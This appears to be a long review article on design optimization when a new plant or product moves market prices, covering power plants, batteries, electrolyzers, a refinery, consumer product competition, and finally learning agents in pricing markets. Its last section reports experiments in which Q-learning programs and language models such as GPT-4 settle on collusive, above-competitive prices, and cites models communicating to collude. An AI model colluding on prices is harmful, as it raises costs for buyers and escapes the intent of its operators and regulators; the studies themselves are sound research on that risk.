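With expensive fuel, the price-taking forecast overstated the 20-year result by $31 million. About $16 million of that error was unrelated to price changes and came from startup costs, which the fixed-price version left out because it looked at each hour separately.

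The price response is clearer for larger plants. In simulations of a plant of about 433 MW, low offers pushed prices down, and the average price rose noticeably once the plant's offer went above $20 per megawatt-hour. Calculations that assumed fixed prices overpredicted the revenue of these larger plants. The simulations ignored congestion on power lines, and Jalving and colleagues expect prices to respond more when a line limits how much power can leave an area.

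In one further run, the optimizer chose the plant's offer price as well as its design. It offered power at $13.25, below the plant's running cost of about $17.50, so that the operator would call on the plant more often. Revenue in the simulation rose from $30.1 million to $30.5 million, but the 20-year result was slightly worse, which the paper attributes to the search stopping at a local optimum. Still, the optimizer found this bidding strategy without information on any particular rival.

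The simulations may not be worth the effort. Jalving and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison for a solar thermal plant, in which treating prices as fixed overstated annual revenue by up to 13 percent. Its researchers doubted that this error justified running thousands of large simulations during design. They recommended designing with fixed prices and then checking the chosen plant in a simulation. The check is needed because a small change can occasionally bring an expensive generator into use and move prices a lot.

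### A battery beside a wind farm

Price taking should be harder to justify for a battery, because a battery earns money by buying or storing power when prices are low and selling it when they are high, and its own sales narrow that gap. *Beyond Price-Taker* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 battery sizes for an 847 MW wind farm on the same test network, ranging from 84.7 to 847 MW of power and from two to ten hours of storage.

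The study calculated the farm's revenue for each size, once at fixed prices and once in a market simulation. Every hour in the simulation, a small optimization program sets the farm's offers, looking four hours ahead and using ten price forecasts based on recent prices.

For the largest battery, the predicted revenue was $100.4 million a year, 178 percent more than the simulated revenue of $36.0 million. The abstract attributes the difference to storage making the farm a more flexible plant that affects the wider market. The conclusion also cites the fixed-price method's assumption that all prices are known in advance. The paper's results allow a rough test of how much each cause matters.

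| | Wind only, fixed prices | Wind only, simulated with hourly offers | Largest battery, fixed prices | Largest battery, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $19.0 million | $23.6 million | $100.4 million | $36.0 million |
| Power sold | 2,090 GWh | 861 GWh | 1,990 GWh | 1,374 GWh |
| Average price at the site, per MWh | $24.56 | $24.55 | $24.56 | $25.00 |
| Hours with a price of $100 or more | 170 | 105 | 170 | 114 |
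| Power sold in those hours | 13.8 GWh | 8.3 GWh | 148.0 GWh | 14.3 GWh |

The average price at the site barely moved. That doesn't settle the matter, because a battery lives on the differences between hours, and the number of expensive hours fell by a third. But it fell just as far when the farm had no battery and only changed its offers, so the battery's own sales can't be the main reason. Suppose anyway that the battery wiped out those 56 hours, that each would have paid $500, and that the farm would have sold at full tilt in all of them. The loss would be about $24 million, well under half of the $64 million gap. (This leaves out hours that stayed above $100 but became cheaper.)

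Perfect foresight looks more important. With fixed prices, the farm sold an average of 871 MW in expensive hours, so the battery was charged and running near full power almost every time. In the simulation, the farm sold an average of 125 MW. The missing sales total 134 GWh, worth $13 million at $100 per megawatt-hour and $67 million at $500, so they could account for the whole gap.

One simulated day, 19 January 2020, shows how this happens. The fixed-price optimizer was given the high evening prices in advance, so it had 8,344 MWh in the battery by 5 p.m. and sold at the maximum rate until 11 p.m. In the simulation, the battery held only 1,512 MWh at 5 p.m. The forecasts missed two spikes of $500 at 9 and 10 p.m., and the farm offered no battery power in either hour. The farm earned $352,000 that day, compared with $595,000 under the fixed-price optimizer. A program that plans only four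 hours ahead is also poorly suited to a battery that takes ten hours to fill, so better planning might have recovered part of the difference.

Unsold power explains less. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the farm with the largest battery left 652 GWh unsold, almost a third of its wind. But the farm without a battery, offering all its power at zero, left 603 GWh unsold and still earned $19.0 million, the same as at fixed prices. Nearly all of the unsold power came at hours when the price was close to zero. When the farm switched to hourly offers on the same grid, unsold power doubled to 1,229 GWh, so about half of that total was unsold because of the farm's own asking prices.

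The farm's earnings strongly suggest that its offers did move prices, but in its favour. Without a battery, the most it could earn at the original prices was $19.0 million, by selling everything. With hourly offers it sold less than half as much power and earned $23.6 million, which is possible only if prices changed, so the farm was acting as a price maker. The average price can stay the same while prices rise in the hours when the farm sells, so the steady average does not establish the paper's claim that the offers did not manipulate the market.

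All 50 battery sizes lose money, and the smallest does best in the simulation. The fixed-price method gives the same ranking for the cases that Chen and colleagues tabulate. Its estimated losses over 30 years are $251 million with no battery, $260 million with the smallest and $2.27 billion with the largest, against simulated losses of $182 million, $240 million and $3.26 billion. For the smallest battery, the fixed-price method even underestimates revenue, at $24.2 million against $25.5 million. It underestimates the loss with the largest battery by about $1 billion, but that battery would be rejected under either method.

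In the preprint, price taking overstates the project's net present value by up to 50 percent. The journal version, *Beyond Price-Taker* (2025), gives 30.4 percent, which matches the two losses for the largest battery. The overstatement of revenue is 178 percent in both versions.

### Electrolyzers, where the choice does change

An electrolyzer uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A nuclear plant that adds one can make hydrogen when electricity is cheap and sell power when it is expensive. Chen, Tumbalam Gooty and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Design of Integrated Energy Systems via Multiscale Market Simulations*, found that the commonly used fixed-price method puts the break-even price of hydrogen 28.5 percent too high. With a hypothetical true break-even price of $1.00 a kilogram, the method would give about $1.29. At any hydrogen price in between, an optimizer with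 fixed electricity prices underestimates the project's profitability and picks the wrong electrolyzer, which causes design loss.

*Conceptual Design of Integrated Energy Systems with Market Interaction Surrogate Models* (Chen, Tumbalam-Gooty and colleagues, 2024) suggests part of the reason. The study simulated 192 years for a 400 MW nuclear plant, varying the size of the electrolyzer and the electricity price below which the plant switches to hydrogen. Diverting power to hydrogen left less electricity for the market, which raised the average price by 1.5 percent. The plant therefore got a higher price for the power it still sold, an effect that a model with fixed prices misses. Its electricity revenue did not fall steadily as the electrolyzer grew.

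The 2023 report also covers a wind farm with an electrolyzer. Assuming fixed prices overstated the project's net present value by 180 percent, and using the surrogate model overstated it by 72 percent. The surrogate also led to a better electrolyzer size than the fixed-price assumption did, one closer to the true best size that the researchers found by extensive simulation. A 72 percent error is too large for budgeting, so the surrogate was more useful here for choosing a design than for forecasting its profit.

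### A refinery that moves its own power price

Large buyers of electricity can also move prices. *Electrified refineries in the Power Flow Network* (Chattopadhyay, Torres and colleagues, 2026) models an oil refinery with electric boilers, electrolyzers, hydrogen storage and carbon capture. The refinery decides each hour how much power to draw, but its equipment is already in place, so the study covers operation and not design.

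Prices came from a simplified model of power flows on a grid with three connection points. For each period of the day, the model was run at different levels of refinery demand, with other customers' demand held fixed. The resulting price curve is made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a generator or power line reaches its limit. On each piece, the price is a·Q + b when the refinery draws Q megawatts, so the hourly bill is a·Q² + b·Q. The alloy buyer's bill has the same formula, but here a and b change with each period.

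The refinery that treated prices as fixed scheduled its electrolyzers for the hours when it expected cheap power, which raised prices in those hours. It expected a cost of $0.767 million but paid $0.824 million, 7.5 percent more. When its formula included the response curve, it paid $0.767 million, about 7 percent less than when it treated prices as fixed (the match with the earlier forecast seems to be a coincidence). The difference between the two payments is money lost through a worse decision, measured after prices had adjusted, unlike most of the gaps in the power plant studies.

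The size of the saving may not carry over to a real grid, because a refinery is an unusually large customer on a network with only three connection points. The authors list larger networks as the next test. They also suggest a practical way to estimate the price curve, by fitting it to the load and price data that US grid operators publish. A refinery would then not need the operator's restricted data, but it would have to separate its own effect on the price from everything else that moves it. In some experiments, a battery operator instead learns how its orders affect the price through its own trading.

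Chattopadhyay and colleagues' optimizer solved the problem in about two seconds when demand elsewhere on the grid was known. When they allowed for uncertainty in that demand, it ran for up to half an hour and stopped with an optimality gap of roughly 6 percent.

### What the optimizer holds

In the surrogate studies, the simulation contains every generator's costs and limits, the demand, the power lines and the operator's rules. The optimizer receives only a fitted response surface, which is a response curve with several inputs. The three networks used by Jalving and colleagues take eight numbers about the plant and return thirteen about its year. Judging by the layer sizes given, the networks contain about 24,000 fitted numbers, none of which represents a particular rival.

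An optimizer can still infer something about the other plants from the surface. If the average price begins to climb once the plant's offer passes $20, for example, some competitors probably have costs near $20. Anyone who wanted to keep an optimizer from learning anything about its rivals would have to consider such clues, though they provide much less information than a counterparty model would.

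Other researchers put the market inside the optimizer. *Profit-Oriented Planning and Multi-Market Operation Model for Hybrid Energy Storage Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an operator who chooses the sizes of two storage systems and their offers in a day-ahead and a real-time market. The model contains two smaller problems in which the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers. These problems determine the prices, so the storage operator can anticipate how each offer changes them. In its results, the system with more power for its size trades on price differences, and the other specializes in selling reserve capacity. This optimizer needs the offers of every wind and gas plant, which the surrogate method would use only offline.

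A weakness of both approaches is that rivals follow fixed rules. In the Prescient simulations, the other generators' offers don't change when the new plant arrives, and Zhang and colleagues take the offers of wind and gas plants as given.

In the small grid described earlier, the 350 MW newcomer brings the peak price down to $30 because the gas plant's owner keeps offering at $30. The owner would then earn nothing above its costs. It could ask $99 and still sell 100 MW, since the only other power available costs $100. The price would be $99, and the newcomer would earn $34,650 in that hour, close to what the price taker had forecast and more than three times the simulated figure. Rivals could also respond by cutting their offers, closing plants or building batteries.

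The long horizon makes this worse, because the 20-year and 30-year results for the steam plant and the battery come from repeating one simulated year. If other developers respond to the same high evening prices by building batteries too, the later years will not resemble the first. A surrogate fitted to the old market would fail for the reason Lucas gave. An equilibrium model would capture some of these responses.

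The last step of Jalving's procedure can't reveal the problem either, because it tests the chosen plant in the same program that produced the training data, with the same rivals making the same offers.

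## Product design studies in which competitors respond

The power plant studies assume that rival generators keep making the same offers whatever the newcomer builds. Engineers who design consumer products have often dropped that assumption, and calculate how competing manufacturers would change their prices, and sometimes their products, in response to a new product. A new bathroom scale has no market price yet, so its manufacturer chooses the price along with the design. The optimizer therefore needs a forecast of how many people will buy each design at each price.

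### From features to sales

The forecast usually comes from a model of consumer choice. Each buyer gets a utility v + ε from each product. The part v depends on the product's features and price, and ε is a random term for everything the researcher can't measure. The buyer picks the product with the highest utility. If the random terms follow a certain bell-like distribution, the share of buyers who choose product j is given by the logit formula:

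share of j = exp(v_j) / (exp(v_0) + Σ exp(v_k))

The sum runs over all the products on sale, and v_0 is the utility of buying none of them.

Suppose two firms sell cordless drills, and v is (W − p)/10, where W is the dollar value that buyers place on a drill's features and p is its price. If W is $100 and p is $90 for both drills, v is 1 for each. With v_0 at 0, each firm gets 42 percent of buyers and 16 percent buy neither drill. If one firm cuts its price to $80 and the other does nothing, the first firm's share rises to 67 percent.

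Researchers estimate the weights in v from surveys or past purchases. Engineers add a model that turns design variables, such as engine size, into features that buyers notice, such as acceleration, and into a unit cost c. The optimizer then looks for the design x and price p with the highest profit:

profit = number of buyers × s × (p − c(x)) − fixed costs

Here s is the product's share from the logit formula. Plain logit uses the same weights for all buyers. Mixed logit calculates the share separately for many simulated buyers, each with different weights, and averages the results.

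Shiau and Michalek (2009), in *Should Designers Worry About Market Systems?*, sort earlier studies by what the competing firms can change.

| What rivals change | When the assumption fits | What the optimizer must know about them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The newcomer is too small to provoke a reaction | Their current products and prices |
| Prices | Soon after a launch, because repricing is quick and redesign is slow | Also their unit costs and how they compete |
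| Prices and designs | A period long enough for everyone to redesign | Also what each of them could build, and at what cost |

Most earlier studies of profit-maximizing design treated competitors as fixed. Shiau and Michalek argue that such studies tend to overestimate what a new product will earn when competitors can react.

### Why rivals can drop out of the design problem

With plain logit demand and a utility that falls in proportion to price, the best battery for a drill doesn't depend on what rival firms sell or charge. Suppose a slightly larger battery is worth $8 more to every buyer and costs $7 more to make. If the firm fits it and raises the price by $8, every buyer is exactly as well off as before, so sales stay the same, rivals have no reason to react, and the firm earns $1 more on each drill. This holds at any starting price and against any number of rivals.

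Shiau and Michalek prove the result from the conditions for maximum profit. Write v as f(x) − b·p, where f(x) is the utility of the design's features and b is the utility that a buyer loses for each dollar of price. In the logit formula, a small increase in v raises the share by s(1 − s) times that increase. At the best price,

(p − c)·(1 − s) = 1/b

and at the best design,

(p − c)·(1 − s)·f′(x) = c′(x)

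Rivals affect these two conditions only through the share s, which enters both in the same factor. Substituting the price condition into the design condition removes that factor:

f′(x)/b = c′(x)

The left side is what buyers would pay for a little more of the feature, and the right side is the cost of adding it. Neither depends on prices, rivals or how the product reaches shops. If only one design meets the condition, it is best whatever the competition does. If several do, the designer has to compare them.

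The best price still depends on rivals, because the markup p − c equals 1/(b(1 − s)) and the firm's market share s depends on what rivals offer. For the drill, b is 0.1, so the best markup is about $11 for a firm with 10 percent of the market and $17 for one with 42 percent. A firm with a large share could therefore choose its design from its customers' tastes and its own costs alone, but would need an equilibrium model to set the price and forecast the profit.

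The theorem has the odd consequence that all firms with the same costs build the same product, and a firm that sells ten models makes ten copies of one. Plain logit allows this because of a known flaw. In the model, a copy of an existing product takes customers from all products in proportion to each product's share, whereas in reality it would mostly take them from the product it copies. *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (2010) also finds that equilibrium prices under logit have counter-intuitive properties, and concludes that markets for differentiated products need a richer model. The theorem is mathematically sound, but its demand model leaves out much of the reason firms sell different products.

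### Buyers who want different things

Now suppose that half the buyers would pay $12 for the larger battery and half would pay $4. The average is still $8, but no single price increase leaves everyone as well off as before. An extra $8 drives away some of the people who hardly care about the battery and attracts some of those who do. The cancellation fails, because the share is now an average over buyers and s no longer enters both conditions as one common factor. The condition for the best design becomes

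c′(x) = Σ w_i·f_i′(x) / Σ w_i·b_i, with w_i = s_i(1 − s_i)

where s_i is the probability that buyer i chooses this product. The weight w_i is largest for buyers who are undecided and close to zero for those who will almost certainly buy or almost certainly won't. Rivals come back into the design problem because they help to determine who is undecided.

Suppose a drill attracts 10 percent of the buyers who value the battery at $12 and 40 percent of those who value it at $4. Both groups are equally sensitive to price. Each group's weight is its share times one minus that share, so the weights are 0.09 and 0.24. The weighted value is about $6.20, and a battery that costs $7 isn't worth adding. If a cheap rival then cuts the firm's share of the second group to 5 percent, the weighted value rises to about $9.20 and the battery is worth adding, even though buyers' tastes haven't changed.

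Shiau and Michalek tested how much this matters with a small car. Two identical manufacturers each choose an engine size, a gear ratio and a wholesale price. A vehicle simulator calculates each design's acceleration and fuel economy, and the buyers' preference weights come from a study published in 1980. Under plain logit, the best engine is 1.54 times the size of the 102-kilowatt base engine. At that size, enlarging the engine by another 1% of the base size gives a buyer about $35 worth of acceleration but loses about $23 worth of fuel economy, and the $12 difference equals the added cost of building it.

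They varied the sales channel instead of the rivals, because a retailer that sets its own margin also changes who buys.

| Sales channel | Retail price, logit | Engine, logit | Retail price, mixed logit | Engine, mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maker's own stores | $13,168 | 1.54 | $17,083 | 2.15 |
| One franchised dealer per maker | $16,593 | 1.54 | $27,062 | 2.26 |
| Two retailers, both selling both cars | $16,831 | 1.54 | $26,654 and $75,471 | 2.24 |
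| One retailer selling both cars | $29,678 | 1.54 | $304,608 | 2.76 |

Under logit, the retail price more than doubles from one channel to another while the engine stays the same, as the theorem requires. Under mixed logit, the engine changes with the channel. Most of that change comes from the last row, where a monopoly retailer charges $304,608 for a small car and sells to fewer than 1 percent of buyers, who hardly notice price. Shiau and Michalek warn that this result may be an artifact of applying the demand model far outside the range of prices used to estimate it. In the other three rows, the engine varies by about 5 percent.

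Replacing logit with mixed logit enlarges the engine by 40 percent even when the makers own the stores, a larger effect than that of any change of channel. In this example a designer would gain more from better data on buyers' tastes than from knowing how the cars are sold. The example doesn't measure how much the engine would change if a rival did something new.

### Three products and their rivals

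Shiau and Michalek (2009), in *Optimal Product Design Under Price Competition*, address that more directly. They take three existing markets, keep the rivals' designs fixed, and add one new product. The optimizer chooses its design and price under different assumptions about the rivals:

- Rivals keep their current prices.
- Rivals reprice, and the newcomer's own price is the best reply to theirs (a Nash equilibrium).
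- Rivals reprice, and the newcomer commits to its price first, having calculated how they will respond (a Stackelberg equilibrium).

To include the repricing, they add each rival's condition for its best price to the optimizer's constraints, much as the model of a large electricity generator includes the small firms' best choices. A solution to these equations isn't always an equilibrium, so they check whether any firm could earn more by changing its price alone. They also calculate what the design chosen under the assumption that rivals' prices stay fixed would earn once the rivals had repriced, with and without a correction to the newcomer's price.

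| | Pain reliever | Bathroom scale | Angle grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing products | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Profit forecast with fixed rivals | $8.60 | $24.0 million | $299 million |
| Profit of that product after rivals reprice | $7.68 | $13.5 million | $244 million |
| The same, with its own price corrected | $7.68 | $13.7 million | $244 million |
| Profit if the optimizer anticipates repricing and commits first | $7.80 | $13.9 million | $244 million |
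| Overstatement by the fixed-rival forecast | 12% | 79% | 22.5% |
| Gain from a better design | 1.2–1.5% | 1.3–1.8% | none |

(The pain reliever's profits are tiny because its simulated market has 30 consumers. The ranges in the last row cover both kinds of equilibrium.)

In these studies, ignoring rivals' responses leads to large forecast errors but only small losses from choosing the wrong design. For the scale, the forecast was too high by $10.5 million, but a better design would have earned only about $0.2 million more. The optimizer that treated rivals as fixed priced its scale at $18.24, below all four existing products, which cost between $19.99 and $29.99. At the new equilibrium, all four cost less than $18.24. Those price cuts of 23 to 43 percent would have hurt any scale the newcomer could have built, so they have little effect on which one it should build.

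A small example shows why forecast error and design loss can differ so much. Suppose a drill with a battery of size x earns 100 − (x − 10)² after rivals reprice, but an optimizer that holds rivals' prices fixed predicts that it earns 150 − (x − 11)². The optimizer chooses size 11 and predicts a profit of 150. The drill earns 99, while the best size would have earned 100. The forecast error of 51 comes mainly from the height of the predicted curve, and the design loss of 1 comes only from the shift of its peak. Profit is nearly flat close to the best design, so the loss grows with the square of that shift. A shift of 5 would reduce profit by 25.

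Rivals therefore cause a large design loss only if they respond very differently to different designs, for instance by starting a price war over one version and ignoring another. The pain reliever is the closest example. When the optimizer accounted for repricing, it cut the aspirin in each tablet from 124 to about 102 milligrams and replaced the removed aspirin with a substitute. The tablet changed noticeably, but profit rose by only 1.5 percent.

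In *Design for Market Systems*, a magazine article for engineers, Michalek (2008) argues that anticipating competitors can mean "designing a different product altogether". The cases support this, but they don't show that the different product earns much more.

The measured forecast errors also include price differences that are not reactions to the new product. Five of the fourteen pain relievers have identical ingredients and costs, but their starting prices run from $4.99 to $7.59. In the calculated equilibrium, all five are priced at about $6.25, so some prices rise after a competitor enters. The starting prices were evidently not an equilibrium of the demand model. Part of the 12 percent, and perhaps of the 79 percent, is therefore the gap between the model and actual shop prices.

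Shiau and Michalek write that their method doesn't require rivals' costs. However, the condition for a rival's best price includes its unit cost, and they had that figure for every product in the three cases. A designer could infer the cost from the rival's current price, but only by assuming that this price is already the most profitable one, which wasn't true of the pain relievers' starting prices.

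The grinder is the weakest of the three cases. Its demand model comes from a survey in which some groups of buyers preferred higher prices, perhaps because they took price as a sign of quality. All four prices in the calculation rose to the $130 upper limit, and one rival's share grew from 1.9 to 10 percent as its price rose from $99. Shiau and Michalek conclude that the data do not support this solution. The unchanged design is not much evidence either way, particularly since the optimizer had only 72 combinations of features to choose from.

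### When engineering limits decide the design

The best design can also depend little on the market because physics, safety or regulation leaves little room to change it. Morrow, Mineroff and Whitefoot (2014), in *Numerically Stable Design Optimization With Price Competition*, studied a vehicle whose maker must fix the design before any firm sets prices. They found that anticipating price competition could matter for forecasting profit but did not necessarily have much effect on the best design. They note that most published examples suggest otherwise, and attribute the difference to the design constraints in their own example.

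When the best design lies against a constraint, it can stay the same even when competitors respond. If buyers would like a larger battery but no more cells fit in the case, a moderate change in rivals' prices changes how much the firm would pay for a larger case but not the size of the battery. In the study by Jalving and colleagues, fixed prices and the market simulation both led to the smallest steam plant allowed. Shiau and Michalek's pain reliever is partly such a case too. In every solution the tablet contained the minimum total of 325 milligrams, no caffeine and no additional ingredients, so competition could only alter the mix of two drugs. Their small car, by contrast, was not at any of its limits.

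These results conflict less than they seem to. A designer could tell in advance which case applies by checking whether the chosen design lies on a constraint and how quickly profit falls on either side of that design. Both checks use the demand model, but neither requires a model of rivals.

Representing rivals is also a practical problem, because a car market has hundreds of models. In *Implications of Competitor Representation on Optimal Design*, Yip, Michalek and Whitefoot (2019) studied the effect of replacing all those products with a few selected ones or a single composite. They derived conditions under which this simplification does not change the best design, though it can still change the best price.

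### One battery for two countries

The decoupling theorem also assumes that unit cost doesn't depend on how many units the firm sells. But many products become cheaper to make with experience. The cost side of the design condition then depends on the firm's sales, and so on its price and its rivals.

*Global Product Design Platforming* (Case, Michalek and Whitefoot, 2023) studies two competing firms that sell plug-in hybrid cars in the United States and China. Each firm chooses its prices, the size of the battery in each country, and whether to use one common battery (a platform) or two different ones. Through learning, every doubling of a battery's output lowers the non-material cost of the pack by a fixed percentage. A common battery combines the output for both countries, so the firm learns faster, but two different batteries suit each country's customers better.

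They computed the equilibrium in two ways for 180 combinations of learning rate and Chinese buyers' willingness to pay for electric range. In the first, the firms take turns reoptimizing all their decisions, each holding the other's fixed, until neither can gain by changing. The second solves both firms' optimality conditions at once. The two methods gave the same platform choices in all 180 cases and battery sizes that differed by at most 0.014 kilowatt-hours, so the results showed no sign of the multiple equilibria that make supply function models hard to use.

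Firms put the same battery in their Chinese and American cars when learning is fast or when buyers in the two countries value range about equally. Otherwise they usually put a small battery in the Chinese car and a large one in the American car. The two firms always make identical choices because the model assumes logit demand and identical costs. In many of the 180 cases the best battery is the smallest or largest allowed (3 or 34 kilowatt-hours), which also limits what competition can change.

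Raising the number of firms from two to ten didn't change whether firms chose one battery or two. Giving each firm ten cars instead of one left the designs unchanged in most cases, but lowered prices by about $100 in the United States and $150 to $300 in China. But these firms compete little with one another. Each car sells in the tens of thousands in two markets that together buy about 31 million cars a year, so it competes mainly with cars from outside this group, which the model combines into a single alternative with fixed appeal. When Case and colleagues made that alternative less attractive, firms chose the common battery in more cases. The result for ten firms therefore does not show that a firm with a third of the market could ignore its competitors.

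Uncertainty about buyers had a much larger effect. Based on the survey behind the model, Chinese buyers' estimated willingness to pay was $79 for each extra mile of electric range, with a standard error of $65. The 180 cases cover the non-negative part of the 95 percent interval, from zero to $208. Over that interval, the best battery size for the Chinese market goes from the smallest allowed to the largest.

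### Calculated markets

Newer methods model both consumers with differing tastes and rivals that change price and design. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design* (2025) estimates a separate set of weights for each consumer and has each simulated consumer buy only the product with the highest utility. This avoids the inflated shares that logit gives to similar products. The method can also compare equilibria computed from estimated tastes with those computed from true tastes. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026) describes a software package for the same kind of calculation. *Endogenous Product Design* (2026) instead uses linear demand, in which the features that make a product useful also determine, at least partly, which other products it competes with. Changing a feature therefore also changes the response curve, which cannot happen under plain logit.

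Shiau and Michalek, and Case and colleagues, calculated all their equilibria from assumed demand, and none of the profits come from a product that a firm launched. In the three product cases, the same demand model produces both the forecast and the profit used to judge it. If that model misrepresents buyers' tastes, neither the forecast error nor the design loss will reflect the mistake. The 79 percent and 1.8 percent figures describe what would happen if buyers chose as the model assumes and rivals set their most profitable prices.

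Real rivals may respond more slowly than the ones in these studies. Case and colleagues note that carmakers' price changes between redesigns are small, often 1 percent or less, whereas the makers of bathroom scales in the calculations cut their prices by at least 23 percent. Shiau and Michalek planned to collect data on firms' past designs to find out in which industries, and over what periods, a game between competitors describes design decisions well.

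## Experiments with agents that learn in markets they move

In the product design studies, the researchers wrote the rivals' pricing behaviour into the optimizer. A program that learns by trial and error might instead infer its rivals' reactions from its own sales, without being told that its choices affect other firms. Several groups have tested this by running learning programs against one another in simulated markets.

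Whatever such a program picks up can take different forms:

- A habit is a rule that has paid off before, such as charging less after the rival has charged less. It fits the rival's reactions without predicting them.
- A forecast is an explicit prediction of what the rival will do after each price that the program might set. A response curve forecasts the effect of everyone's reactions together.
- A model of the rival's reasoning represents its aims, costs or information. This is a counterparty model, and it can predict reactions to situations that have never come up.

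All three can produce the same prices. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look inside the program or change something that only one of them would respond to.

### Two pricing programs and a table of 3,375 numbers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products at a unit cost of 1. Buyers choose according to the logit formula. If each firm charges its best price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22 for every 100 potential buyers. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 34 on each product. Separate firms would find that price hard to maintain, because a firm that cut from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn 41 in that period and leave its rival with 20. High prices can last only if a price cut reduces the firm's later profits.

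Each firm left its pricing to a Q-learning program, a simple kind of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two firms could have charged in the last period and a column for every price that it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price after that pair of prices. After every period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

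new value = (1 − α)·old value + α·(profit + δ·highest value in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. The program usually charges the price with the highest value in the current row and sometimes picks a price at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price falls from 100 percent at the start to about 2 percent after a million periods.

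Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Average profits were 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. In the main experiment the figure was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues calculated each program's best reply to the other's final rule. In about half the sessions, both programs were already playing their best replies. On average, programs gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit by not doing so. Programs that could not see past prices, or that gave future profit a low weight, earned little more than competitive profits.

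To see what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their learned rules. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the total profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average.

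The program that had been forced to cut its price also kept it low in the following period, although its rival had not yet reacted. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as anticipating the punishment, but the program's table has no place for a prediction of the rival's price. It has a row for periods in which the program charged little and the rival charged a lot. Low prices have the highest value in that row because, in past play, the rival's next price was low. The researchers can be sure that this is a habit because they can read every cell of the table.

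Another of their tests also makes it unlikely that the programs model their rivals' reasoning. They paired fully trained programs with new partners that had learned in the same market with the same aim. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A program that understood why a profit-seeking rival punishes price cuts should have lost much less.

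Learning this way is slow. With mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. A design optimizer could train in a simulation instead, but the rematching test suggests that strategies learned against simulated rivals would transfer poorly to real ones.

### Language models in the same market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave the same pricing job to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In each of 300 periods, the model received its unit cost, a ceiling price, the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, and the notes it wrote to itself in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. It did not receive the demand formula, and nobody told it that its competitor was a computer program.

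Before the two-firm experiment, the researchers tested several models as the only seller. GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price on its own response curve within 100 periods in all three of its runs, and none of the other four models reliably did. It had a head start over a Q-learning program because language models already contain a good deal of economics. When the researchers asked fresh agents with no sales data whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, every answer was yes. In a later comparison, 12 of 12 runs reached the monopoly price when the agent kept its notes between periods, and only 6 of 12 did when the researchers erased them.

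In the two-firm experiment, every agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit and explore different strategies. One version of the prompt, called the profit prompt below, also had an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, included a mention of risky or aggressive experiments and a statement that a price below the competitor's usually leads to more sales. Neither contained any suggestion to cooperate with the competitor or punish it.

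With both prompts, prices settled above the competitive price of 1.47. Agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 each, 55 percent of the way to the monopoly profit. Agents with the profit prompt charged considerably more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. Results were similar when demand varied at random. In repeated auctions where the winner pays its own bid, agents told that lower bids mean higher profits kept 11.5 percent of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6 percent for agents told that higher bids win more often.

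The agents' notes can be searched for a forecast. Of some 88,000 sentences that the agents wrote as plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Agents given the profit prompt wrote a disproportionate share of them. A written reason may have nothing to do with the decision that follows it, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing the notes changed prices. They reset completed runs to an early period, erased the agent's notes, and inserted one sentence from another run that warned against starting a price war. The agents then set prices 0.039 higher than they originally had, about 9 percent of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the researchers inserted a sentence in favour of undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes could have changed prices by itself, but it cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions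 after the two insertions.

So a written forecast of the rival's reaction affects the price. The experiment cannot show that the forecast came from studying this particular rival, because warnings about price wars are common in business writing and GPT-4 could have produced them without any data. The experiment also cannot show whether the agent models the rival's reasoning. Testing that would require two rivals with the same price history but different costs or aims, to see whether the agent treats them differently.

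It is also uncertain how strongly the agents punished price cuts. With the profit prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.01 in the period after its rival cut its price by 0.10. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about 0.002. Fish and colleagues interpret the pattern as a reward-and-punishment scheme. But even after accounting for agents' tendency to stay near their own last price, a permanent cut of 0.10 by the rival would lower a profit-prompt agent's price by only about 0.02 in the long run. By that estimate, undercutting would be profitable, since a firm that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would face a rival at about 1.87 and earn 39 per period instead of 34. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt did earn more.

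The estimate averages over the price changes in ordinary play, and agents may react more sharply to a large cut. A forced cut like the one in Calvano's experiment would test this better. On the present evidence, the high prices could come as much from a reluctance to undercut as from fear of this rival. Buyers face the same high prices either way, but a competitor that noticed the reluctance could exploit it.

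Fish and colleagues reran the profit prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, or 43 percent of the way to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but it still priced above the competitive level. In a 2025 follow-up, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, in which competing models communicated with one another to collude.

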